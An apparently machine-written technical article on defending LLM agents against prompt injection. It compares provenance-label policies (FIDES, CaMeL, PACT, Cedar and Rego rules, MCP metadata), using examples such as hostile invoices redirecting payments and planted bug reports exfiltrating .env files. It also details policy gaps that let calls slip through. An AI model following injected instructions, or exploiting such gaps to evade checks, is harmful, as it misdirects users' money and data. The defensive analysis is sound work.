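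More data made Agent-Sentry slightly worse at blocking attacks. Some patterns that had seemed to occur only in attacks also turned up in normal work, so the system could no longer block them outright and had to refer them to the judge. Even with data from every run, 62 percent of the banking runs and 70 percent of the Slack runs followed patterns that normal use and attacks shared. Attacks also got through most often in those two areas, at 13.2 and 18.6 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for travel.

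## Rules that read the labels: whole calls and single arguments

A label affects a tool call only if a policy checks the label. Some policies set one requirement for the whole call, while others set a separate requirement for each argument. The difference matters for Ana because an ordinary invoice payment mixes trusted and untrusted values in one call.

### The two basic rules in FIDES

Costa and colleagues give two rules that the FIDES policy engine can check before a tool runs:

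- **Consequential actions:** a call with real consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the call itself and all its arguments are trusted. In symbols, the integrity half of ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ must be T.
- **Confidentiality:** a call may send an argument through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the argument. If R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of readers on the argument's label, the rule requires R ⊆ S. For an e-mail, R contains the recipients, and for a group chat it contains the members.

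The confidentiality rule only limits where data can go, so it doesn't stop prompt injection by itself. A hostile e-mail could still make the agent cancel a meeting, or send a colleague a document that she is allowed to read but nobody asked for. The first rule alone lets the agent send a secret to someone who isn't on the reader list, as long as nothing untrusted influenced the call.

Ana's payment to the account ending 7731 fails both rules. The first rule blocks the call because the amount and the memo are untrusted, even if the agent hides the invoice in variables. The second blocks it because only Ana may read the memo.

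### Robust declassification

People often want to share confidential data with someone new. If Ana tells the agent to send Northwind its supplier number, the message breaks the confidentiality rule, but she meant to send it. A system with robust declassification permits such a disclosure only when untrusted content didn't prompt it. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) divides this into two conditions: an attacker can influence neither the decision to disclose data nor the choice of which data.

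*Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) illustrates the first condition with two tiny programs. Here s is a secret, p is public, and the attacker controls u:

```
p := s
if u = 1 then p := s
```

The first program satisfies robust declassification even though it always publishes the secret. The second never publishes more than the first, but it fails because the attacker decides whether the secret is published. The property therefore doesn't measure whether a disclosure is wise.

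The second condition covers swaps, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) describes as cases where an attacker might replace the information meant for release with some other secret. Suppose Ana tells the agent to send Northwind "the document they asked for", and the e-mail from outside asks for the payroll file. Ana decided to disclose a document, but the e-mail's sender chose which one.

*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) defines the property as a requirement that two runs with different attacks produce the same disclosures. It adds that strict enforcement rules out endorsement, which means deliberately raising a value's integrity label, because endorsed data may legitimately influence later disclosures. A company that lets staff approve untrusted data therefore needs a weaker version of the property.

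Costa and colleagues describe enforcing only their first rule, without the second, as a form of robust declassification. Any disclosure that breaks the confidentiality rule then happens in a trusted context, so they assume it was intentional. But they used a looser policy for sending e-mail in their AgentDojo experiments. It allows a message if the call's own label is trusted, or if all the recipients may read the message and it contains no untrusted link. The labels of the arguments therefore can't block a message in a trusted call.

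That policy protects the decision to disclose but not the choice of data. In the payroll example, the planner could have a quarantined model extract the document's name from the e-mail, then fetch the file into a variable and attach it. The planner never reads the e-mail, so the call stays trusted and the payroll file goes out. The policy doesn't protect the choice of recipient either, so it would also allow the attack on Willison's design in which planted meeting notes supply a false address for Bob.

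### Why one requirement per call isn't enough

Fan and colleagues use their example of the web page and the boss to prove what they call a separation theorem. They compare two calls to `send_email(recipient, body)`. The body comes from a web page in both calls, but the recipient comes from the user in the harmless call and from the web page in the attack.

They then define a flat monitor, which has one setting for each tool. If the setting is "high", the monitor blocks the call whenever any argument falls below a fixed trust threshold. If it is "low", the monitor lets the call through. The least trusted argument comes from the web page in both calls, so every flat monitor either blocks both the harmless e-mail and the attack or allows both. A contract that requires a user-supplied recipient but accepts any body allows the harmless e-mail and blocks the attack.

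The argument also covers rules that Fan and colleagues don't include in their definition. A rule that uses only the call's own label fails if the planner kept the web page in a variable, because both calls are then trusted. A rule that uses only the arguments' joined label fails because the join is the same in both calls. Checking each argument against one shared threshold also fails, since all the arguments pass exactly when the least trusted one does, so the requirements have to differ between arguments.

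The theorem proves only that such pairs of calls exist, which is already clear from the example. It doesn't show how common they are or which real systems are flat. SPA is close to flat because it has a single requirement for each tool.

Whole-call rules also have advantages. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM, which gives each tool call the lowest trust level of any data that contributed to it. The paper defends this approach as simple, deterministic and easy to audit. For a tool that changes a password, where every argument should be trusted, a whole-call rule works as well as one that checks each argument separately.

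### Roles and contracts in PACT

PACT gives each tool a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles. Each role has a default trust requirement.

| Role | What the argument does | Examples | Default requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | fixes where the action takes effect | recipient, web address, file path, account | user or higher |
| Command | fixes what operation runs | shell command, query that changes data | trusted, or user for some tools |
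| Credential | supplies a secret | password, access token | trusted |
| Content | carries a payload | message body, summary, report | may be external |
| Selector | picks an object | identifier, filter | depends on the tool |
| Control | changes how the tool behaves | overwrite flag, mode | a conservative default |

The trust levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted, user, tool output and external. "Trusted" is for constants that the framework generates, so a value Ana types is labeled "user", one step below. The formulas below use this order, which is PACT's and the reverse of the one in FIDES.

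Every value v carries a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩, where O is the set of sources that contributed to it, τ is its trust level, and B is the set of obligations, or conditions, that it has yet to meet. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps every source and every obligation, and it takes the lower trust level. Before a tool runs, the monitor checks three conditions for each argument:

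1. τ(v) ≥ τ_min: the value is at least as trusted as the contract requires.
2. O(v) ∩ F = ∅: none of its sources is in F, the contract's list of forbidden origins.
3. B(v) ∪ Q ⊆ Discharged: the value has met its own obligations and any others, Q, that the contract adds.

PACT blocks the call if any argument fails, although its most detailed contracts let a trusted procedure certify a failing value for a particular role.

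The list of forbidden origins catches values that can meet a minimum trust level because they have passed through another tool. A tool's contract sets the trust level of whatever the tool returns, so if an internal tool reformats text from a web page, the result can be labeled "tool output", one step above "external". Its set of sources still includes the web page. Fan and colleagues give the example of such a value reaching a tool that deploys a configuration, where a ban on web pages as an origin would stop it.

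A company can also write coarser contracts when it doesn't know what a tool's arguments do. At the coarsest level, PACT requires every argument to be fully trusted, which excludes even text that the user typed. The next level sets one threshold for all arguments, and the third uses roles. In a test where PACT received the correct label for every value, it blocked all attacks at each level, and the share of legitimate work it allowed rose from 8.3 to 58.3 to 100 percent. Missing information about a tool therefore makes PACT block more legitimate work but doesn't let attacks through, provided that what the contract states is correct.

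### Both kinds of rule on Ana's payment

PACT's default rule for targets would refuse Ana's payment to the correct account. Ana never typed the account number ending 7731. The agent got it from the vendor record, and PACT treats the result of an internal tool as "tool output", which is below the "user" level that targets require. The rule also refuses the call whenever a user describes a destination and leaves the agent to look it up.

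The company could declare the vendor system a trusted source. Alternatively, it could lower the minimum for this one argument and forbid e-mail as an origin. The second option gives this contract:

| Argument | Source and trust level | Role | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, Northwind | Ana's request, user | target | user or higher | pass |
| Account ending 7731 | vendor record, tool output | target | tool output or higher, no e-mail | pass |
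| Account ending 0092 | invoice, external | target | tool output or higher, no e-mail | fail |
| Amount, 4,180 euros | invoice, external | content | external, but must match a purchase order | pass if it matches |
| Memo | vendor record and invoice, external | content | external | pass |

If the amount matches the purchase order and the agent keeps the invoice in variables, the different rules produce these decisions:

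| Rule | Payment to 7731 | Payment to 0092 |
|---|---|---|
| The call and all its arguments must be trusted | deny | deny |
| Only the call's own label must be trusted | allow | allow |
| PACT's default for targets | deny | deny |
| The contract above | allow | deny |

Only the last rule separates the payments, and it took some knowledge of how the company pays its suppliers to write it.

The amount doesn't fit any of PACT's roles well. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues blocks a payment if either the payee or the amount is tainted. This prevents inflated invoices, but Ana would have to type every amount herself. Treating the amount as ordinary content would let an outsider set it. Checking the amount against the purchase order is a compromise that tests the number itself and ignores where it came from.

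The memo passes even though it contains the supplier number, which outsiders aren't supposed to see. PACT's tags record sources and trust but not permitted readers. The company could forbid the vendor record as a source for memos, but that would also block harmless details from the record. The confidentiality rule in FIDES suits this problem better because it compares the memo's permitted readers with its recipients.

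### PACT's controlled tests

Fan and colleagues tested these rules on 17 scenarios involving e-mail, files, code, calendars and other tools. Each defence received the correct provenance, so the test measured the rules and not the monitor's ability to infer sources. The reported error counts imply that nine scenarios were legitimate calls and eight were attacks.

| Defence | Legitimate calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
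|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| FIDES, reimplemented | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL, reimplemented | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| PACT with roles | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

PACT's perfect score is unsurprising because Fan and colleagues designed the scenarios around the distinction their contracts make. They ran 50 more scenarios, 30 attacks written after they had finalized the contracts, and 75 runs in which the agent had to replan over up to 20 steps. PACT made no errors in these either. The attacks written afterwards are better evidence, though the same team wrote them.

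Without roles, PACT still blocked every attack, but the share of legitimate work it allowed fell from 100 to 40 percent. Roles therefore prevent needless refusals. The record of sources from earlier steps helps stop attacks, since PACT blocked only 80 percent of them without it.

The evidence for roles is weaker on AgentDojo with inferred labels. Requiring "user" trust for every argument blocked all attacks and completed 14.4 percent of tasks. Accepting any source blocked 92.6 percent of attacks and completed 18.6 percent of tasks. PACT with roles blocked 96.3 percent and also completed 18.6 percent. With 97 user tasks and 27 attacks, PACT with roles completed about four more tasks than the strict version and blocked one more attack than the loose version.

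The benefits also depend on assigning the right roles. PACT still blocked 94.5 percent of attacks when Fan and colleagues gave a random tenth of the arguments the wrong role, but only 40 percent when they labelled every target as content. Misleading names could cause systematic mistakes like this. In some payment systems, for instance, the reference field determines which customer's balance receives the money. A contract that classed every "memo" or "reference" as content could let an attacker redirect the money to another balance.

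### Do FIDES and CaMeL judge only whole calls?

In FIDES, every argument can have its own label. Costa and colleagues describe a rule for `send_message(recipient, message)` that requires a trusted recipient but lets the message draw on an untrusted web search. Fan and colleagues use almost the same example to say that a whole-call policy can't let the body of an e-mail depend on a web page while keeping the recipient under the user's control. They say FIDES and CaMeL both work at the level of the whole call, but the papers on these systems contradict this.

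CaMeL's policy functions likewise receive each argument with its own capabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues include a rule that refuses a direct message if its recipient is untrusted but doesn't check the message text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* makes a similar distinction when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another. The argument that holds the instructions must not depend on any tool's output, but a second argument may carry data from tools.

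The criticism does apply to how Costa and colleagues tested FIDES. Their AgentDojo policies for sending money and changing passwords checked only the label on the call and ignored the arguments. Under those policies, a planner that put the account ending 0092 in a variable could have sent money to that account. FIDES can express the better rule, but its published results don't show how well that rule works.

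This also affects how to read PACT's 17-scenario test. Fan and colleagues compared PACT with their own reimplementations, which they say reproduce the mechanisms but not the complete systems. In each of the eight attacks, untrusted content filled an argument that should have been trusted, so the strict FIDES rule would have blocked them all. A rule requiring trust only for the sensitive arguments would also have blocked them, and would have allowed the legitimate calls. The FIDES baseline missed five of the attacks, so it evidently used neither rule. On a further 25 scenarios from fields such as healthcare and online shopping, it blocked all 11 attacks but allowed only 5 of 14 legitimate calls. These figures probably reflect the policies chosen for the baseline more than what FIDES can do.

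PACT's main contribution is its defaults. In CaMeL, whoever writes the policy for `pay_invoice` has to remember to check `account`. PACT recognizes an account as a target and protects it unless someone relaxes the contract. Forgetting is a risk because a per-argument rule covers only the arguments it names. For example, a policy in *The LLMbda Calculus* requires the subject and body of an e-mail to be trusted but doesn't test the recipient.

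Per-argument rules also need separate labels on individual fields, such as the account number and the notes in the vendor record. *Causality Laundering* points out that these labels achieve nothing if every field inherits the record's trust level.

### Would a list of approved accounts be enough?

The company could do without labels and require the account number to match Northwind's entry in the vendor record, whatever the number's source. For Ana's payment, that is the better check. It works on the finished call, needs no changes to the agent, and can't fail because a monitor inferred the wrong source.

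Matching the account number against the vendor record also gives the right answer in two cases where an origin rule doesn't. If Northwind's invoice shows the correct account and the agent copies it from there, an origin rule blocks a legitimate payment. If Ana believes the fraudulent invoice and types the number ending 0092 herself, an origin rule allows the payment because the number came from the user.

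However, a rule that accepts any approved supplier's account would let a hostile invoice redirect Northwind's money to another supplier on the list. The decision point has to check that the account belongs to the vendor named in the call, so the vendor's name also needs protection.

Checking values works best when there is a short, reliable list of correct answers for each request. Many arguments have no such list. A command to delete a folder may come from a programmer's request or from an instruction hidden in a downloaded file, and the command is identical in both cases. Similarly, everyone in a company's staff directory is a valid e-mail recipient. If the salary file is addressed to a colleague, only the origin of the address shows whether Ana chose that recipient or an attacker did through a planted message.

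Some policies check both an argument's value and its label. Costa and colleagues' e-mail policy does this for untrusted links, because a link can carry data to an attacker's server. The software looks at the value to find the link and at the label to decide whether to accept it. For payments, a sensible order is to match the account against the vendor record first, then use provenance for whatever that check leaves unresolved.

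A simple origin rule fails on other tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send 50 dollars. The details have to come from an untrusted page, so a rule that allows only trusted arguments blocks the request. The friend probably isn't on any approved list the company has either, so someone would have to approve the details.

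*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a user asks a coding agent to add a software package without naming one, so the agent has to take the name from a public catalogue. A contract for `install_package(name)` that requires the name to come from the user makes the task impossible, and one that accepts names from the catalogue also accepts the attacker's package. In the paper's main experiment, the description of the attacker's package falsely claimed that a competing package was no longer maintained, and the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 trials. A list of packages that the company had already reviewed would help if it left out the attacker's. If both packages were on the list, both would pass the checks on value and origin, and neither check would detect that a false claim had determined the agent's choice.

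## Passing labels to a policy engine

A rule about the origin of Ana's account number works only if the decision point receives that origin with the call. Many policy engines are stateless, meaning they evaluate each request by itself and keep no history. Socket, a software security company, describes the engine in the Agent Governance Toolkit this way. The toolkit is an open-source project for controlling agents at run time that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. The engine accepts rules in YAML, Cedar or Rego, Open Policy Agent's language. A stateless engine can still apply rules about origin if a trusted component that followed the run adds origin labels to every request.

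The orchestrator, the software that runs the agent loop, is the obvious component to add the labels because every tool result and every proposed call passes through it. It can put them in a part of the message that the model can't write to.

### Labels in the tool call

Microsoft has built a prototype that passes labels through MCP. It puts them in the `_meta` field of both tool calls and results. MCP provides this field for extra data, which software can ignore if it doesn't recognize it. A tool that supports labels can work out its result's label from its arguments' labels and from any outside sources it used during the call.

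The labels form a JSON object whose keys are addresses in JSONPath, a standard notation for pointing at parts of a JSON document. The address `$` means the whole call, and `$.arguments.account` means the account. In this format, Ana's payment to the wrong account might look like this if the agent had kept the invoice in variables:

```
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "vendor": "Northwind",
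    "account": "...0092",
    "amount": 4180,
    "memo": "Invoice 1047, supplier no. 2231"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$":
        {"integrity": "trusted", "confidentiality": ["ana", "ben"]},
      "$.arguments.account":
        {"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": ["ana"]},
      "$.arguments.amount":
        {"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": ["ana"]},
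      "$.arguments.memo":
        {"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": ["ana"]}
    }
  }
}
```

The vendor has no label of its own, so it inherits the one on `$`. A label passes down to everything nested inside its node, and up to any container without an explicit label.

Inheritance keeps the messages short, but it can hide a missing label. If the orchestrator lost the label on the account, the account would inherit "trusted" from the whole call, and a rule that checks the account's label would let the payment through. An orchestrator can avoid this by explicitly labeling every authority-bearing argument, even when the label matches the one on `$`.

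A policy that checks only the label on `$` can also miss restrictions on the values inside the call. In Microsoft's example, an agent posts news of an upcoming model to a channel in Teams, the company's chat service. The label on `$` is untrusted and public, while the message text is trusted and has only two permitted readers. Because `$` has an explicit label, it stays public even though the call contains restricted text. That label evidently describes the context in which the model proposed the call, rather than the join of all the labels inside.

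### Policies from the server and the labelling gateway

A server can also send a policy with each tool by including the policy's text, or the name of a well-known policy, in the tool's `_meta` field when it lists its tools. The policy engine evaluates the policy on the labelled call and returns allow, deny or ask, where "ask" sends the call to a person.

The prototype's policies are written in Rego, with two additions. The first is the function `ifc.label`, which returns the label that applies to an address after inheritance is resolved. The second lets a policy call tools on the server to look up facts, such as who belongs to a channel, as long as those tools are read-only and closed-world.

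The people who build a server know best what its arguments do, so they are well placed to write its policies. But a malicious server could advertise a policy that allows everything. This is the forged-contract problem again, so a company would have to review policies from outside servers or replace them with its own.

Microsoft offers its labelling gateway for servers that supply neither labels nor policies. The gateway labels results, advertises policies on behalf of those servers, and has a tool called `eval_policy`, which clients call to get a decision. The gateway is the decision point and the client is the enforcement point, so a client that never called `eval_policy` could presumably still run a server's tool.

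Each tool in the gateway needs a labelling function, a description of its output's structure, and a Rego policy, which can be built-in. So far the gateway supports selected tools from Work IQ, a set of Microsoft servers for services such as mail and Teams.

Policies based on the annotations that MCP tools already carry take less work to set up. One such policy could allow a read-only tool that contacts the outside world, such as a web search, to run only if all its arguments are public, because the search terms leave the company. Another could require a person's approval for every call to a tool annotated as "destructive".

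### Tracing the policy for a Teams message

Microsoft published the full Rego policy for the Teams tool. The policy looks up the channel's members and removes everyone who may read the message text. Whoever remains is in a set called `missing`. It then takes the first outcome whose condition holds:

1. **Allow** if the label on `$` is trusted.
2. **Allow** if `missing` is empty.
3. **Ask** if the size of `missing` is zero or more.
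4. **Deny** otherwise.

Suppose the text is Priya's preview of the quarterly sales figures, which only she and Alex may read. The first three rows below follow directly from the policy, and the last two depend on how Rego treats unusual inputs.

| Label on `$` | Situation | `missing` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | Alex, Priya and Marco are in the channel | Marco | allow |
| untrusted | Alex and Priya are in the channel | nobody | allow |
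| untrusted | Alex, Priya and Marco are in the channel | Marco | ask |
| untrusted | the member lookup fails | nobody | allow |
| untrusted | the text is public, with all three in the channel | all three | ask |

The first row is the policy's version of robust declassification. In the third row, the person who reviews the call gets a message that contains Marco's user ID.

The policy almost never reaches "deny", because the condition for "ask" is that a set has zero or more members, which is always true. But to return "ask", the policy must also build a message for the reviewer with `sprintf`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, a Rego expression that refers to an undefined value is itself undefined, and `sprintf` gives no result if one of its inputs is undefined. Without the message, the policy falls through to "deny". This could happen if the server returned user IDs as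 numbers and the step that joins them into text failed.

Under standard Rego rules, a failed member lookup produces "allow", not "deny". The policy gathers the members' IDs with a comprehension, an expression that builds a set from every item meeting a condition. Without a member list, no item meets the condition, so the comprehension returns an empty set, which is a valid value. `missing` is then empty too, and the policy treats everyone in the channel as allowed to read the text.

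The result in the last row has a similar cause. The word "public" isn't a list of people, so the set of permitted readers is empty and the policy requires approval to post something anyone may read. Microsoft's additions to Rego might handle both cases differently, for instance by stopping with an error when a lookup fails, so anyone who copies the policy should test both cases.

The failed lookup would end in "deny" if the second "allow" also required at least one channel member and "ask" required `missing` to contain at least one person.

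The policy has a larger gap, even when there is no error, because it never checks who chose the channel. If the orchestrator took the channel's address from a hostile e-mail through a variable, the context would stay trusted and the first condition would allow the message, whatever it contained. In an untrusted context, an attacker could still pick any channel whose members are all permitted readers and have the agent post there. The call already carries a label for the channel, so a rule could prevent this by requiring `ifc.label("$.arguments.channelId")` to be trusted before allowing the message, and otherwise referring the decision to a person.

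### A Cedar rule for the account

Cedar has no function like `ifc.label`, so the enforcement point would have to work out the account's label and put it in the request's context. Suppose it adds an attribute called `accountIntegrity`. Following the syntax in Cedar's documentation, a company could write:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"pay_invoice",
    resource
)
when {
    context.accountIntegrity == "untrusted"
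};
```

A separate policy already permits Ana's agent to pay invoices below 5,000 euros. For the account ending 7731, the attribute is "trusted", so the new rule doesn't apply and the payment goes through. For the account ending 0092, the rule applies and blocks the payment.

The rule fails if the attribute is missing, because reading a missing attribute causes an error and Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. The older policy still permits the payment, so the engine returns "allow". One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud computing, demonstrates the same failure with a rule that forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. For connections from other networks, the software omitted the attribute instead of setting it to false, so the rule never took effect.

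Cedar's designers considered denying every request when a policy fails, but rejected the idea because one faulty policy added to a hundred good ones could then stop an entire application. Cedar still lists any errors in its response, so an enforcement point can refuse a payment whenever a policy failed, even if the decision was "allow".

It is safer to write the rule so that a missing label also blocks the call. Cedar's `has` operator tests whether an attribute exists:

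```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"pay_invoice",
    resource
)
unless {
    context has accountIntegrity &&
    context.accountIntegrity == "trusted"
};
```

| Label on the account | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | allow | allow |
| untrusted | deny | deny |
| unknown | allow | deny |
| missing | allow | deny |

A company could instead add the requirement to the policy that permits payments. A missing label would then make that policy fail, and Cedar would deny the payment by default. But another "permit" policy, written for a different purpose, might still allow the payment, whereas a "forbid" policy overrides any "permit".

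Cedar can also check policies against a schema before use, and it reports an error if a policy reads an attribute the schema doesn't define. This catches a misspelled name in the rule, but not a wrong label sent by the enforcement point. If the enforcement point applies Microsoft's inheritance rule to an account whose label got lost, it will fill in "trusted" from `$`, and even the second rule will allow the payment. It should therefore pass on only a label that someone attached to the account itself.

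Neither rule works as written on the AWS gateway, which limits the context to the tool's input parameters. Adding `accountIntegrity` as a parameter would be worse than leaving it out, because the model fills in the parameters and could then mark the account number it supplied as trusted. Cedar also returns only allow or deny, so a company that wants a person to review doubtful payments has to build that step into the enforcement point.

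### What developers can use

Four pieces of software from Microsoft and GitHub implement parts of this design:

| Software | What it labels | What it enforces | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | each tool result as a whole | nothing | optional feature |
| Labelling gateway | tool results, including single fields | nothing itself; evaluates Rego policies for clients | open source, selected Work IQ tools |
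| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | the context | built-in rules for selected GitHub tools | experimental flag |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents | items in tool results, and the context | up to two settings per tool | experimental, Python only |

A developer gets labels from GitHub's server by adding the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels` to the server's configuration. When a search covers several repositories, the server joins their labels, so one private repository makes the whole result private. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, separate labels would be useful only if the enforcement software could keep the items apart, because the model receives the results as one block and could copy any part of it anywhere.

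The label "private" doesn't name any readers, so the client looks up who has access to the repository when the agent is about to send data somewhere. This keeps the list current, but someone who joined the repository after the agent read the file also counts as a permitted reader.

The published descriptions of GitHub's labels don't fully agree. Microsoft says that issues from private repositories are trusted, while the issue-listing function documented on pkg.go.dev always marks them untrusted, which is safer. The field name has also varied. A code change by gokhanarkan, a GitHub developer, put the label for search results under `_meta.ifc`, whereas Microsoft's example tool call uses `com.github.ifc/labels`. Software that looks for only one name would miss labels stored under the other.

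A developer can turn on label tracking in Copilot CLI by setting `FIDES_IFC=true` when starting it. The program then attaches its context label to `$` in every call. This is enough to stop an agent from leaking a private repository to a public one, but not to distinguish Ana's two accounts. The built-in rules cover only some of GitHub's tools and no other servers.

Developers can apply the module in Microsoft Agent Framework to their own tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. In one report, an attacker tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post the contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but its contents are labelled private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. The module therefore blocks the comment or, if the developer prefers, asks the user.

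In this example, the agent reads files partly so it can quote source code in its replies. But the file-reading tool labels every file private, including files from public repositories. Once the agent reads any file, even a harmless quotation needs the user's approval. Labeling files by their repository's visibility, as the example already does for bug reports, would avoid many of those prompts.

Each tool has two settings, which specify whether it accepts untrusted data and how confidential its data may be. The module checks both settings against the context label, so both apply to the call as a whole. Per-argument rules would require extra code or another policy engine.

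Microsoft's announcement from May says that the module treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. Microsoft's later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and says that a tool the developer forgot to label therefore fails closed. That is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because the module will treat salaries as public if a developer forgets to label the tool that returns them. The documentation also says that a tool without a label inherits the combined label of its inputs, but doesn't explain how this fits with the default. A developer should set both defaults explicitly and test how the module handles a tool without a label.

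The module also has a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Microsoft recommends running an existing agent this way first, to see how much legitimate work the rules would interrupt.

### Gateways from other vendors

GitHub uses integrity levels differently in the gateway for its Agentic Workflows, which run agents on repositories. It describes policies that can restrict an agent to certain repositories and to content above a minimum integrity level. This keeps low-integrity content away from the agent, so the software has less to track afterwards. The approach wouldn't suit Ana's agent, which has to read the outsider's invoice to learn the amount.

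Other gateways can consult a policy engine on MCP traffic, and labels could be added there later. *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) connects the open-source gateway agentgateway to Microsoft's toolkit. MuleSoft's *MCP Attribute-Based Access Control Policy* applies Cedar rules to the user's service tier, network address, request headers or identity claims. None of these would distinguish between Ana's two payments.

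### Proposals for a standard

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard format for these labels. In March 2026, there were five open proposals for new tool annotations or related features, according to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). SEP-1913, a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity, is the closest of these to provenance labels.

The discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* includes a summary of the draft, which lists markers for sensitive, private and possibly malicious results, and a field that attributes data to its sources. Requests can carry a trust context, the markers persist as data moves through a session, and mixed results such as search hits can have a marker for each item. If the trust context is a single marker for the whole request, the draft will support rules that apply to a whole call but won't be enough to check Ana's account.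 The developer kapil8811 has started an experimental Python library for it.

The protocol's existing annotations are only hints. According to the Model Context Protocol post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked early on how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The post adds that if a proposal is useful only when the annotation is true, it belongs in the authorization layer or the runtime. Labels that determine whether a payment goes through are useful only if they are true, so a standard for them would also have to specify which components may write a label and whose labels a decision point should accept.

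The post recommends trying out new ideas in `_meta` first, as Microsoft has done. Standardizing such a field later has a precedent in an accepted Model Context Protocol proposal, which uses `_meta` for identifiers that help developers trace a request across systems. Until the labels are standardized, ordinary clients will ignore them. A company can connect GitHub's labelling server to such a client without breaking anything, but it gets no protection from the labels.

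Microsoft plans to work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) community on a proposal for labels and policies. An interest group on annotations, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, is considering related questions. Its charter, published by MCP, still lists whether tool responses should have annotations at all as an open question. The group can only make recommendations.

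## Using provenance to enforce separation of duty

The rules so far protect Ana's company from outsiders. Now suppose the account ending 7731 belongs to Ben, who entered it in Northwind's vendor record last week. Ana's agent looks up the record and proposes the payment. Company policy requires a member of the finance staff to approve it, and Ben does.

The account passes a rule that requires a trusted source, because the company trusts the vendor record. Matching the account against the record doesn't help either, since Ben changed the record. The company needs separation of duty, a rule that no single party may perform two conflicting steps of one transaction. Here, those steps are setting the account and approving the payment.

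### Comparing writers with approvers

A trusted/untrusted label can't express this conflict. If Ben approves one payment to an account he entered and another to an account his colleague Carla entered, both accounts are trusted, so a rule that uses only that label treats the payments the same. If the company marked Ben's edits as untrusted, it would also block payments that Carla had properly approved. Extra trust levels wouldn't help, because both people are trusted and the problem is that the same person entered the account and approved the payment to it.

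The set of possible writers on the account's label contains the missing name. If W is that set and A is the set of people who approve the payment, the rule is:

W ∩ A = ∅

| Writers of the account | Approver | W ∩ A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ben | Ben | deny |
| Ben | Carla | nobody | allow |
| Carla | Ben | nobody | allow |
| Ben and Carla | Carla | Carla | deny |

An ordinary integrity rule could list each tool's acceptable writers in advance. Here the list is "all finance staff except the approver", so it changes with each approval, and the decision point needs the approver's identity as well as the label. The rule won't stop Ben and Carla from committing fraud together.

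### Too many writers, or the wrong one

Writer sets grow whenever the agent combines data, which leads to false conflicts. If the vendor record has a single label and Carla once corrected Northwind's phone number, she and Ben both count as writers of the account, and neither can approve the payment. Without an edit history, everyone who has permission to edit the record counts as a writer, which might leave no eligible approver.

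The agent's own tracking adds more possible writers. In FIDES, Ana becomes a possible writer of the account because her request supplied the search term. A company may well want to stop people from approving payments they requested, but it should write that as a separate rule. With the basic planner, if the agent pays 20 suppliers in one conversation, the label on the last payment lists the writers of all 20 records.

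Labeling each field separately removes some of these conflicts, and so does testing only the account instead of the whole call. The remaining conflicts at least cause refusals, which somebody will notice.

The other, less obvious weakness is that the rule works only if the vendor system records the person behind each edit. Suppose Ben asks the agent to change Northwind's account, and the agent logs in to the vendor system with its own service account, `payments-agent`. The system records `payments-agent` as the writer, so when Ben approves the payment, the two sets don't overlap and the rule allows it. If the company also records approvals under `payments-agent`, the sets always overlap and the rule blocks every payment.

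### From Clark and Wilson to dynamic separation of duty

In 1987, Clark and Wilson contrasted commercial computer security with military security and made separation of duty central to the commercial kind. In their model, people can change important data only through certified programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. The company must write that list so that no one person can carry out conflicting steps.

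The simplest such list would bar everyone who can edit vendor records from approving payments. This is a heavy restriction in a small finance department, because Ben couldn't approve payments even to suppliers whose records he had never edited. Dynamic separation of duty depends on what each person has done, so Ben could approve those payments but not payments to Northwind.

Nash and Poland discuss Clark and Wilson's claim that a lattice model isn't sufficient. They describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice that can't be implemented solely with mechanisms based on TCSEC, the US Defense Department's security criteria. They also examine a widely used product that protects financial transactions with separation of duty but satisfies neither TCSEC nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

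Assigning permissions to job roles doesn't solve the problem either. *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties*, by Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr, shows that the standard role-based model can't express the object-based form of separation of duty that Nash and Poland introduced. Under this form, one person may hold two conflicting roles but may not use both on the same object. For example, a student may review other people's homework but not their own.

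Ben's fraud involves two objects, the vendor record and the payment. A check on the payment's own history would find his approval but not his edit to the vendor record, so the system also needs to record that the payment used the account he entered.

### Following the payment back to Ben

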